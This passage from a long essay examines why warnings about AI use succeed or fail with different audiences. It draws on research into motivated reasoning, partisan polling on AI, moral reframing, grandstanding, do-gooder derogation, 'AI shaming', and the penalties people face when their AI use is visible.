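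Kahan's argument works only if people lose nothing by being wrong. That is roughly true of opinions about whether the government should regulate AI companies, but not of a parent deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice about a child's dose of medicine, because the child may suffer the same evening. His reasoning therefore gives more reason to expect group loyalty to affect debates about AI policy than responses to advice about using AI. Personal danger doesn't always override loyalty, though. Republicans in the United States were much less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated against Covid-19, although people who refused the vaccine bore much of the risk themselves.

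Kahan also thinks that few facts become signs of loyalty to a group. Americans don't split by politics over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. Writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group, he treats political outlook as a rough guide to the groups people have ties with. He doesn't think many people define themselves by ideology.

### Knowledge and disagreement about climate change

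Kahan and colleagues tested the common explanation that the public is indifferent to climate change because people don't understand the science. They asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, gave them questions on science and arithmetic, and measured their values. Those who favoured clear social ranks and thought people should look after themselves rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and shared responsibility rated it at 7.4.

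The gap between the two groups was widest among the people who scored highest on knowledge, whereas it should have narrowed as knowledge rose if ignorance were causing it. Higher scores went with slightly less concern in the first group (a correlation of −.12) and slightly more in the second (.08). These relationships are weak. Knowledge accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation within either group, while the two groups were more than four points apart.

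A survey also can't show that people used their knowledge to defend their side, because people who know more science may also follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks. Kahan and colleagues offered group loyalty as a provisional explanation and called for experiments.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues ran such an experiment in spring 2013 and reported it in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). It became the best-known evidence for Kahan's theory. They gave 1,111 US adults a table of four numbers and asked what it showed. Some people were told the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others were told they described crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

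The numbers were deliberately misleading. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives one version of the task, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The right way to compare them is by proportion. Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. Many people instead conclude that gun control increases crime, because 223 is by far the largest number. Swapping the labels "rose" and "fell" reverses the right answer, but the calculation is no easier.

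Overall, 59 per cent of people read the table incorrectly. When it was about skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about a gun ban, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Among people with high numerical skill, those whose politics the right answer suited were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose politics it didn't suit. Among people with low skill, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people did the sum when they disliked the obvious answer and otherwise accepted it.

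The theory became famous for the claim that skill makes bias worse, but that claim rested on a 20-point difference (45 versus 25). The margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find that people who are better with numbers are more biased. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, published their analysis plan in advance, repeated the task with about 3,000 people, and found no general tendency of this kind. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found that their 746 participants read the data in their own side's favour, but that skilled people were no worse. Kahan objected to some of the early reports of failed replication, arguing in correspondence published on Andrew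 Gelman's blog (2018) that the studies were too small or differed in design and sample.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer that objection. They used a random sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as Kahan had, and checked with one of the original researchers that the sample was suitable. They tested four topics besides gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numerical skill helped them by the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control the pattern was, if anything, the reverse of Kahan's. The bias was 19 points among the less skilled half and 2 points among the more skilled half, although that difference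 could be due to chance.

The evidence therefore supports a modest bias towards one's own side, but not the idea that evidence can't persuade clever people, so explaining a risk can still work. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) report in a conference poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, that political bias dropped significantly when they simplified the numerical problem. So a warning that says "Ten in every hundred answers were wrong" should be harder to misread in favour of one's own side than a table.

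### Loyalty or honest doubt

Even the modest bias may not come from group loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments change several things at once. When researchers switch a study's result from one that suits Republicans to one that suits Democrats, they also switch it from one Republicans had reason to expect to one that surprises them. People are more suspicious of surprising results even when group loyalty isn't involved.

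Suppose that gun bans either reduce crime or increase it, and that two people see a study reporting an increase. Beforehand, the first person thought there was an 80 per cent chance that bans reduce crime, and the second thought there was a 20 per cent chance. Both assume that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer, and that the other half are flawed and give the right answer only half the time.

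For the first person, the chance that the study is sound and reports an increase is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the chance that it is flawed and reports an increase is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that the study is sound is therefore 0.10 ÷ 0.35, or 29 per cent. For the second person, the same calculation gives 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or 62 per cent. Two honest people who began with equal trust in research now differ widely in how much they trust the same study, although neither considered their friends or party.

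Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking people's views on each topic before showing them the table. Controlling for those views reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. So political identity seems to cause some bias beyond the effect of earlier beliefs, though a single question may not capture everything a person already believes.

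The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A father who has checked fifty chatbot answers against the medicine packet and found them all correct has grounds to doubt a warning that chatbots get doses wrong. He needs evidence about cases he hasn't met, such as a product sold in two strengths. Another father who doubts the warning because it sounds like something the other side would say may need to hear it from someone else.

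### Changing who makes the argument

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested that second remedy with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. American states were then arguing over whether to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. The experiment involved 1,538 adults in three groups. One group gave its views on the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading any arguments. Another first read one argument for compulsory vaccination and one against. The largest group read the same two arguments, each beneath a photograph of an invented professor and a list of his books. One professor had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another had written *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

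Balanced arguments about the vaccine increased disagreement over its risk. On a four-point scale of perceived risk, the gap between people with hierarchical, individualist values and people with egalitarian, communal ones was 0.16 without arguments and 0.57 with them. Both groups became more worried, but the gap grew because the first group's rating rose by 0.71 points and the second's by only 0.30.

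The gap was 0.83 when each professor argued the side readers would expect from his books, and fell to 0.16 when they swapped sides. Kahan and colleagues calculated these figures from a statistical model that explained only 7 per cent of the variation in people's views. The objection about earlier beliefs applies here too, since it is reasonable to think that someone who shares your values has weighed the things you care about.

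Even so, the result suggests that a warning can persuade more people if it comes from someone they would not expect to give it. For example, the best person to warn keen chatbot users about relying on chatbots for medicine doses might be a programmer who uses chatbots all day but still calls a pharmacist about medicine.

### Corrections that were supposed to backfire

A stronger claim than Kahan's is that facts which threaten people's politics make them believe the opposite. It comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Students read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added a correction saying that an official investigation had found no stockpiles. Conservative students who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the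 weapons than conservative students who did not. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect, and many journalists and campaigners came to treat it as a general law.

Later research has not supported a general backfire effect, in which correcting a mistaken belief strengthens it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 politically divisive issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely. No correction made people more convinced of the mistake. Brendan Nyhan similarly concluded in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades or is outweighed by what politicians and the media continue to say.

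Fading from memory is a more serious problem for warnings about AI than backfire. A correction succeeds in a study if people believe it when surveyed, but a parent has to remember a warning about medicine doses from chatbots months later, while using one at night. Advice printed on the medicine box would be there when the parent needed it.

These experiments are evidence against a common argument for saying nothing, that facts will only make the other side hold its views more firmly. They do not settle whether moralised warnings backfire, because Wood and Porter's corrections stated facts and accused nobody.

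### Has AI become a party issue?

Kahan's theory applies only where a person's position on a risk has come to show which group they belong to. By that test, the dangers of AI were not a party issue in the United States in 2025. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report a Pew survey in which 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 47.0 per cent of Republicans and 48.7 per cent of Democrats thought AI very or extremely risky for society.

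The near-equality in Pew's survey may have been temporary. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were concerned fell from 59 to 50 per cent, while the share of Democrats who were concerned rose from 46 to 51 per cent.

Republicans and Democrats already differ in whom they trust to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union. These views can change quickly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden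 as president during that period, so people seem to have been judging the government more than the technology.

Views of AI companies are also starting to divide by party. The Washington Times (2026), reporting that year's Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, says that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, which the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using, the gap was 1 point. The newspaper also says that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with its report that 35 per cent of them had become more positive about AI in the past year. If the gap in reputation is real, Republicans and Democrats may come to hear a safety warning that carries OpenAI's name differently, as the liberals and conservatives in Engagious's focus groups already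 did with the names of AI company heads.

A survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 shows which worries about AI divide the parties. The figures below, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are the percentages who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. Heavy users are those who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, and non-users are those who had not used it at all in that time.

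| Expected negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 41 | 36 | 54 | 29 |
| The environment | 58 | 37 | 54 | 46 |
| Jobs | 66 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| Education and skills | 46 | 33 | 49 | 31 |
| Personal privacy | 74 | 65 | 68 | 69 |

The parties differ most over the environment, which divided them long before chatbots. A warning about AI's electricity use is therefore more likely to sound like one party's opinion than a warning about wrong answers is. The 5-point gap over AI's effect on the country could be due to chance. Similar shares of Democrats (20 per cent) and Republicans (19 per cent) had not used AI in the past month.

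Democrats and Republicans have moved together on some matters. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. Majorities in both parties also thought the government had done too little on regulation, though the majority was much larger among Democrats (80 per cent) than Republicans (58 per cent).

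Whether a risk turns into a party issue may depend on how it first becomes public. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, compare the HPV vaccine with the one against hepatitis B, another virus that can spread through sex and cause cancer. Hepatitis B vaccination became compulsory for children through routine administrative decisions, with little public dispute. They blame decisions by the HPV vaccine's manufacturer for pushing that vaccine into state legislatures, where Republicans and Democrats took sides.

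Legislatures already deal with AI regulation, but advice about using chatbots need not become a political matter too. Pharmacists could routinely give the dosing warning along with the instruction to finish a course of antibiotics. A campaign that put the same warning beside attacks on AI companies might help hold those companies to account, as Bender and Muldowney want, but it would also give readers a reason to ask which party the warning came from.

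### Users, artists, programmers and teachers

In the Annenberg survey, people's views of AI's effect on the country differed far more by how much they used AI than by party. Among non-users, 54 per cent expected the effect to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Heavy users were much less worried than non-users about education and skills, but just as worried about privacy and jobs. If they had made AI part of their identity and rejected all criticism of it, they should have been less worried about all of these.

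That pattern has at least three possible explanations. Heavy users may have learned things with AI and be reporting their experience. They may instead be defending themselves, since a claim that AI weakens skills is partly a claim about them, whereas threats to privacy and jobs come mainly from companies and employers. This second explanation fits the people in Engagious's focus groups who rejected the line that AI makes people dumber. Or people who expected less harm from AI may have been more willing to start using it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, but any of them would make heavy users more receptive to a warning about privacy than to one about their own declining abilities.

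Professions may matter more than political parties, because colleagues can punish disagreement every day. Kahan's examples of this pressure were a refinery and an English department. An illustrator who tells other illustrators that image generators are useful risks the same punishment, as does a programmer who doubts coding tools in an office that admires enthusiasm for them. Teachers could face pressure in either direction, depending on whether their school treats AI mainly as a way to cheat or as a skill pupils need. If condemning AI also protects a profession's standing, its members have another reason to discourage disagreement.

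No experiment like Kahan's seems to have compared these professions' responses to warnings about AI. His theory predicts that people will be too quick to accept warnings that suit their group, a prediction campaigners tend to overlook. An illustrator may believe an exaggerated claim about AI's water use as readily as a programmer dismisses a sound one about errors in generated code. The weak charges Cecile complains of, such as harm from infrasound, could survive among critics of AI for this reason. Warnings therefore need the same checking whether or not a group welcomes them.

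### Arguments in the audience's own moral terms

Kahan and colleagues recommended that communicators present policies in ways that fit the values of different groups. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer developed a version of this called moral reframing, in which people argue for a position in their audience's moral terms rather than their own. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they noted that campaigners usually describe pollution as harm, a concern that is strongest among liberals. When conservatives instead read an appeal to purity that described how dirty and contaminated the environment had become, their support for protecting it came close to that of liberals. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they reported that conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after an argument that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans.

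People rarely appeal to their audience's values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, fewer than one in ten appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do. Critics of AI may make the same mistake when they tell programmers about the exploitation of artists. Programmers might care more about not leaving colleagues to repair code that nobody understood. That is also a moral argument, and it concerns the programmers' own conduct.

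The method has limits for warnings about AI. It requires a known audience, but a public poster reaches everyone. It also adds little where people already share the relevant value, such as a child's safety. Writing one warning about doses for conservatives and another for liberals might even suggest to readers that the two groups are supposed to disagree.

Changing the moral language of a warning also cannot settle a disagreement about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, many of them leading figures in AI. On human extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what. Values and definitions mattered more in disagreements about relationships with AI companions. One guest accepted that such companions reduce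 loneliness but denied that comfort from an artificial partner was the same good as comfort from a person. These results cover only the reasons people gave in public, and Kahan would expect people loyal to a group to express that loyalty as a disagreement about facts. Still, moral reframing looks better suited to warnings about AI companions than to forecasts of unemployment.

The most direct evidence on technology suggests that moral messages have a further drawback. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues gave US adults messages opposing crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Some messages made a moral case and others a practical one, such as the expense. Both kinds persuaded people, but the moral messages also made them more inclined to see the matter as one of right and wrong and less willing to compromise. The practical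 messages made people less inclined to see it as a moral matter.

Many Americans do not yet see AI in moral terms. Eom and colleagues found that 24 per cent agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, 39 per cent disagreed and the rest took neither side. A campaigner who wants a lasting ban on hiring algorithms may want more people to see AI as a moral issue. An agency that expects to revise its advice as chatbots improve has reason to prefer the practical message, since it persuaded people without making them harder to persuade again.

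## When is a warning heard as a claim to superiority?

A writer who says "Only a careless parent would risk a child's life to avoid a phone call" implies that they are careful themselves. A parent might agree with the writer about doses, not mind being told what to do and belong to no group that the warning threatens, yet still object to the writer's air of superiority. If people admire those who condemn carelessness, writers have a reason to add blame even when it doesn't help the reader.

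### Why condemning others can pay

Criticising somebody takes effort and can start a quarrel, so it is not obvious why people who have suffered no harm would bother. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that punishing selfish people advertises one's own trustworthiness. They treat punishment as a costly signal, a sign that others can believe because it is harder to produce for someone who lacks the quality it advertises. A peacock's tail is the usual example, since a sickly bird could not grow one. In *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*, a Live Science article, one of the researchers describes an office in which Dan criticises Ted for going on Facebook. Their colleague Charlotte may conclude that Dan would not slack off on an important project.

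Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that anyone who criticises Ted loses 3 points to awkwardness but gains 2 from Charlotte's trust. Dan works hard and gains another 2 points when his colleagues do too, so speaking up leaves him 1 point better off. A secret shirker gains nothing from a harder-working office and would lose 1 point by speaking up. Only hard workers then criticise Ted, and Charlotte is right to trust whoever does. If criticising Ted weren't awkward, the shirker would gain 2 points by joining in, and Charlotte could no longer tell shirkers from hard workers.

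In experiments using games played for money, Jordan and colleagues found that people trusted punishers more, and that punishers did behave in a more trustworthy way. Helping at one's own expense was a stronger signal, and later work supports that. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*, participants spent more on both punishing and helping when somebody was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and people preferred helpful partners more strongly than punitive ones. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that helping without first checking the cost was a sign of trustworthiness, but punishing without checking was not. The evidence that observers saw such helpers as more trustworthy was mixed. Overall, helping seems to win more trust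 than condemnation, though condemnation can win some.

Signalling may also explain why people dislike hypocrites, an idea Jordan has developed in later work. If people take condemnation of a habit as a sign that the speaker doesn't share it, a speaker who does share it has gained their trust by deceiving them. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) gives the example of a politician who calls breaches of Covid-19 rules selfish and then breaks the rules. People often distrust such blamers. The fan-fiction writers who denounced AI while pasting from Claude are a similar case. On this account, someone who admits to the habit deceives nobody, so "I used to ask chatbots about doses, until one got my son's wrong" should cause less resentment than the same advice from someone who claims never to have been tempted.

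### Moral talk as display

In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke describe grandstanding as using moral talk to promote oneself. A grandstander contributes to a public discussion largely because they want others to think well of their morals, though they may also want reform. Tosi and Warmke's test is whether the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody had come to admire them.

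They describe five typical forms. Comments under an AI-generated picture could illustrate all of them:

- Piling on: the twentieth commenter repeats that the picture is a disgrace, to show which side they are on.
- Ramping up: one commenter asks for a label, the next wants a ban, and a third proposes writing to the poster's employer.
- Trumping up: someone finds a moral problem where there is none, for instance in the poster's use of a spell-checker.
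- Excessive emotion: someone declares that the picture made them physically sick, because strong outrage suggests strong conviction.
- Claims of self-evidence: someone refuses to speak to anybody who can't see what is wrong with it.

Ramping up and trumping up are the most harmful to safety warnings because they alter the claim about danger. People who compete to sound concerned have a reason to exaggerate. Tosi and Warmke also predict, but did not measure, "outrage exhaustion", in which listeners lose the ability to tell when outrage indicates a serious wrong. If critics sound equally appalled by a chatbot-written birthday card and a chatbot-calculated dose, a parent can no longer tell from their tone which one matters. Tosi and Warmke accept that grandstanding sometimes draws attention to a neglected injustice, and they don't recommend blaming others for it.

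In Prindle Institute's *Moral Grandstanding with Brandon Warmke* (2021), Warmke contrasts two remarks about people who might be spreading illness. In the plain one, the speaker says that they may infect their parents and grandparents, and perhaps deserve blame. In the grandstanding one, the speaker is "absolutely disgusted" with millennials for putting fun before family values, and ends with "Do better." Both make a moral point, but the grandstanding remark is more about the speaker's feelings than the infection.

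Tosi and Warmke define grandstanding by its motive, which listeners can't observe. When an interviewer asked how anyone could tell it from ordinary moral talk, Warmke began with evidence that people do use public discussion to promote themselves, but that evidence doesn't show which speakers are doing so. In a review of their later book, *Grandstanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Westra also objects that people who want moral respect don't always want to rank above others. A nurse might condemn careless dosing because she wants other nurses to accept her as an equal.

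### Listeners who expect a judgement

People can also sense superiority in someone who has said nothing. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) studied this through meat-eaters' opinions of vegetarians. In its first study, 47 American students who ate meat wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47 per cent of them gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". On a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to 3 (extremely moral), the students rated vegetarians only 0.32 points above meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −.52).

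This correlation could also mean that people who already disliked vegetarians assumed the worst of them. Minson and Monin therefore ran an experiment with 255 students. Half considered how vegetarians would judge their morals before rating vegetarians on traits such as intelligence and kindness, and half gave the ratings first. The first group rated vegetarians less favourably, at 3.79 compared with 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher is worse. The difference is small, but it came from answering four questions, and no vegetarian had expressed an opinion.

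The students' fears were exaggerated. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate them at −1.14, but the vegetarians' actual rating was −0.33, which was still negative but much milder. Similarly, parents who have heard enough contempt for chatbot users may expect it even from a poison centre that never mentions blame.

People can disparage a speaker without rejecting the advice. After the experiment, students who had been able to mark vegetarians down were slightly less favourable to eating meat (4.92 on a seven-point scale) than those who had thought about the judgement without a chance to respond (5.15). A third group that had not thought about the judgement scored 4.85. Minson and Monin suggest that people who have already criticised the messenger feel less need to attack the message. They call this idea speculative because they had not predicted the result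 and the difference was not clearly distinguishable from chance. It would fit Coppock's view that people can dislike a message and still move towards it.

Minson and Monin also describe an earlier experiment by Monin and two other colleagues that may matter more for public warnings. Participants read about someone who had refused to pick a culprit from a line-up in which the obvious suspect was the only African American, and who had called the task offensive. People who had not done the task preferred this rebel to someone who accused the suspect, but people who had just accused the suspect themselves disliked the rebel, apparently because they assumed the rebel would dislike them. A moralised warning about AI may likewise earn the speaker admiration from people who don't use chatbots and resentment from people who do, so praise is a poor guide to whether the warning reached those who needed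 it.

A listener's complaint about the speaker's motives should be treated with the same caution. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* (2023) argues that people mostly accuse others of hypocrisy when they feel threatened and want to dismiss a message. Accusing someone of virtue signalling may serve the same purpose. Some critics do hold others to a higher standard than themselves. *Being good to look good*, by Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, found signs of this among people who wanted a good reputation and described themselves as moral. But someone whose habits have just been criticised is badly placed to judge whether the critic has such a double standard.

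### Sarkar's argument about class

Advait Sarkar applies the idea of status to AI. He uses the term "AI shaming" for six kinds of judgement, which differ in whether anyone used AI and whether the target is a person or a piece of work.

| Use of AI | Judging the person | Judging the work |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Shaming: thinking worse of someone for using AI | Hard blaming: putting the work's faults down to AI |
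| Suspected | Allegation: thinking worse of someone who may have used AI | Soft blaming: guessing that AI explains the work's faults |
| None | Slur: belittling someone by comparing their own work to AI's | Disparagement: belittling the work by the same comparison |

These distinctions help separate warnings from insults. Hard blaming can be informative, because it connects a known cause to a fault that others can check. A slur gives no information about AI use, since everyone knows no AI was used. A statement such as "Chatbots get medicine doses wrong" fits nowhere in the table, because it judges neither a user nor a particular piece of work.

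Sarkar argues that AI shaming is "boundary work", a term from the sociology of science for how members of a profession mark off their work from that of outsiders. Lawyers, academics, designers and other knowledge workers spent years acquiring skills that protected their income and standing. AI lets people without that education do some of the same work, so the professionals, perhaps without realising it, defend their position by treating the newcomers' methods as shameful. Sarkar compares this to laws that kept luxuries for the upper ranks, such as Henry VIII's ban on crimson and blue velvet for anyone below a knight, which rulers usually justified by appealing to morality or taste. He also cites Baudelaire's complaint that photography, helped by "the stupidity of the multitude", would corrupt art.

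Sarkar collects evidence that some groups are more likely than others to be accused of using AI. One study found that AI detectors wrongly flagged over 60 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers, compared with 5 per cent of those by native speakers. In another, participants were more likely to suspect a freelancer of using AI if the profile suggested an East Asian identity rather than a white American one, and they were less likely to hire freelancers they suspected. Readers treat the word "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, although it is common in Nigerian English. These findings are good reasons to distrust such accusations, whatever the accusers' motives.

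The evidence about motives is weaker. Sarkar infers class anxiety mainly from quotations from essays, social media and institutional rules. A motive that people may not know they have is hard to test, but his account implies that people should judge AI use most harshly in work that professionals want to protect. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Kent's summary of six studies by Scott Claessens and two colleagues with 3,935 British participants, reports evidence against this. Participants thought worst of people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, which no profession guards, and saw them as lazier, less caring and less trustworthy. They were far milder about code and schedules. The participants were not professionals judging their own field, so Sarkar could still be right about professionals, but class can't explain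 most of the disapproval in these studies.

A warning that protects the speaker's status may still be true. A doctor who tells patients not to ask chatbots about doses protects the medical profession's authority, but chatbots do get doses wrong. When a motive looks suspicious, the sensible response is to check the claim. Sarkar largely agrees. He says the critics' reasons, which include lost jobs, errors and the use of other people's work, may well be true and justify a negative judgement. He also worries that people will use the charge of classism to dismiss real problems, and accepts that shaming may be the only way some people can answer powerful companies. He leaves open how to separate fair criticism from snobbery. The same point about motive applies to Sarkar himself, since he works at Microsoft Research and Microsoft sells AI assistants, but that doesn't refute anything he says about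 shaming.

### What happens when others can see the AI use

People who expect others to look down on AI use may use AI less, even when it would help them. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in a field experiment with 450 American freelancers hired in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for short-term work. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". They chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch. Almog told them the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

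The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of workers could return for a second session at double the pay. A human resources specialist would score them first. Almog told all the workers that this evaluator was instructed to consider only how accurate each of them would be at the same AI-assisted task. He randomly divided the workers into three groups. For one, the evaluator would see only the final accuracy. For the other two, the evaluator would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. In one of these two groups, workers also learned that Almog had assured the evaluator of their strong record.

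The two groups whose AI use was visible behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them.

| Per cent | AI use hidden from the evaluator | AI use visible to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5 | 26.2 |
| The same, counting only pictures where the AI disagreed | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| First answers that were correct | 55.3 | 56.1 |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1 | 76.4 |
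| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7 | 18.5 |

The small difference in first answers could easily be due to chance. Visibility lowered final accuracy, by the equivalent of between one and two extra mistakes per worker, because it led workers to reject good advice (underreliance, in the terms used earlier). Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first choice, but they were no more accurate and became no better at spotting when the AI was wrong. When Almog randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the switches in the results of workers whose use was private, their gain from the AI fell almost to that of workers whose use was visible.

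The reassurance about workers' records made no difference. Some workers said that it had raised the evaluator's expectations, which they then tried to meet by using the AI less. Almog also asked workers which of three qualities he should praise in their public feedback. Among those whose feedback would not mention how much they used AI, 11.9 per cent chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8 per cent of those who thought it would. He concludes that workers feared looking unsure of themselves, but he had reminded the second group that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which could have suggested the fear to them.

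Their expectation was accurate, at least about one another. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score 20 real profiles, each showing only accuracy and AI use, with a financial incentive to pick whoever would be most accurate next time. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while an extra point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three switches to the AI's answer therefore counted against a worker slightly more than one mistake. Unaided skill should have mattered little, because the AI would be available again in the second session, even if evaluators reasoned that, of two workers with equal results, the one who needed less help was more skilled.

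In Almog's model, such a penalty distorts a worker's choice between their own answer and the AI's. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their own answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is no greater than *κ*. If each unit of visible AI use is as bad for them as losing *λ* units of accuracy, they should switch only when *p* is no greater than *κ* − *λ*. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.36, the cut-off falls to 0.49, so a worker who expected that penalty would keep an answer they thought 50 per cent likely to be right rather than switch to one that was 85 per cent likely to be right.

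Nobody in this experiment received a moralised warning. It shows how expecting to be thought less of can affect people even without one, and it concerns competence more than virtue. The AI also outperformed every unaided worker on the task. Where AI is often wrong, the same reluctance to rely on it might prevent mistakes. Almog cites other evidence of penalties for using AI at work, including experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) and a study in which physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

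### Hidden use and unreported mistakes

Almog's workers reduced their AI use because they could not hide it, but most office workers can hide theirs. *'AI shame' is running rampant in the corporate sector* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 American workers in which 48.8 per cent admitted hiding their use of AI at work to avoid judgement, as did 53.4 per cent of top executives. WalkMe, the software company that ran the survey, sells help with introducing new technology, so it benefits from the impression that firms are managing AI badly. Concern for status can also lead people to exaggerate their AI use. Among the youngest workers, 28.4 per cent said they exaggerated it to some people, and 13.5 per cent played it down to others.

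In the Kent studies, people who used AI for personal messages made a worse impression even when they admitted it, gave good reasons and finished the message themselves. Someone who expects this has little to gain from disclosing AI use.

*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 19 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. A trainee solicitor avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues, who she thought looked down on it. A cybersecurity engineer kept quiet about using it because her employer's rules were still in draft. Another participant used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and did not tell her, because she "thought I was a genius" and he liked being the person others came to.

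Shame only partly explained why people hid their AI use. Some didn't mention it because their colleagues cared only about results. Others removed signs of AI because the output was bland or wrong, and saw their ability to correct it as proof of their expertise. Such corrections can make work safer. One lecturer, however, used his university's guidance on detecting students' AI use to remove words such as "delves" from his own writing, which makes AI use harder to notice without making the content more accurate.

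Concealment can make mistakes more likely in several ways:

- Colleagues who check the work don't know to look for typical chatbot errors.
- People who discover such an error keep it to themselves, since reporting it would reveal how they work. A data analyst in the study had at first assumed that ChatGPT's fast answers about formulas were right, and learned otherwise by trying them. Her colleagues can avoid the same mistake only if she tells them.
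- Good methods don't spread. A software engineer learned in a weekly meeting that colleagues used an AI assistant to test code, and then looked into doing the same. The woman with the broken formula learned nothing about using AI.
- Managers write rules for the AI use they know about, which may be a small part of the total.

Xia and colleagues did not count errors, and their 19 interviews can't show how often any of this happens. They infer the cost partly from earlier research, which found that organisations lost skills because people didn't discuss how they had built their spreadsheets. The mechanism is plausible, and it is strongest where one person's unchecked work can hurt another. A junior doctor who expects colleagues to think less of her for consulting a chatbot has a reason not to mention it when she asks them to check a dose.

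### What makes a warning look like a bid for status

Nobody seems to have tested directly when people take a warning about AI as a claim to superiority. Four conditions probably make that reaction more likely, and the evidence for them varies.

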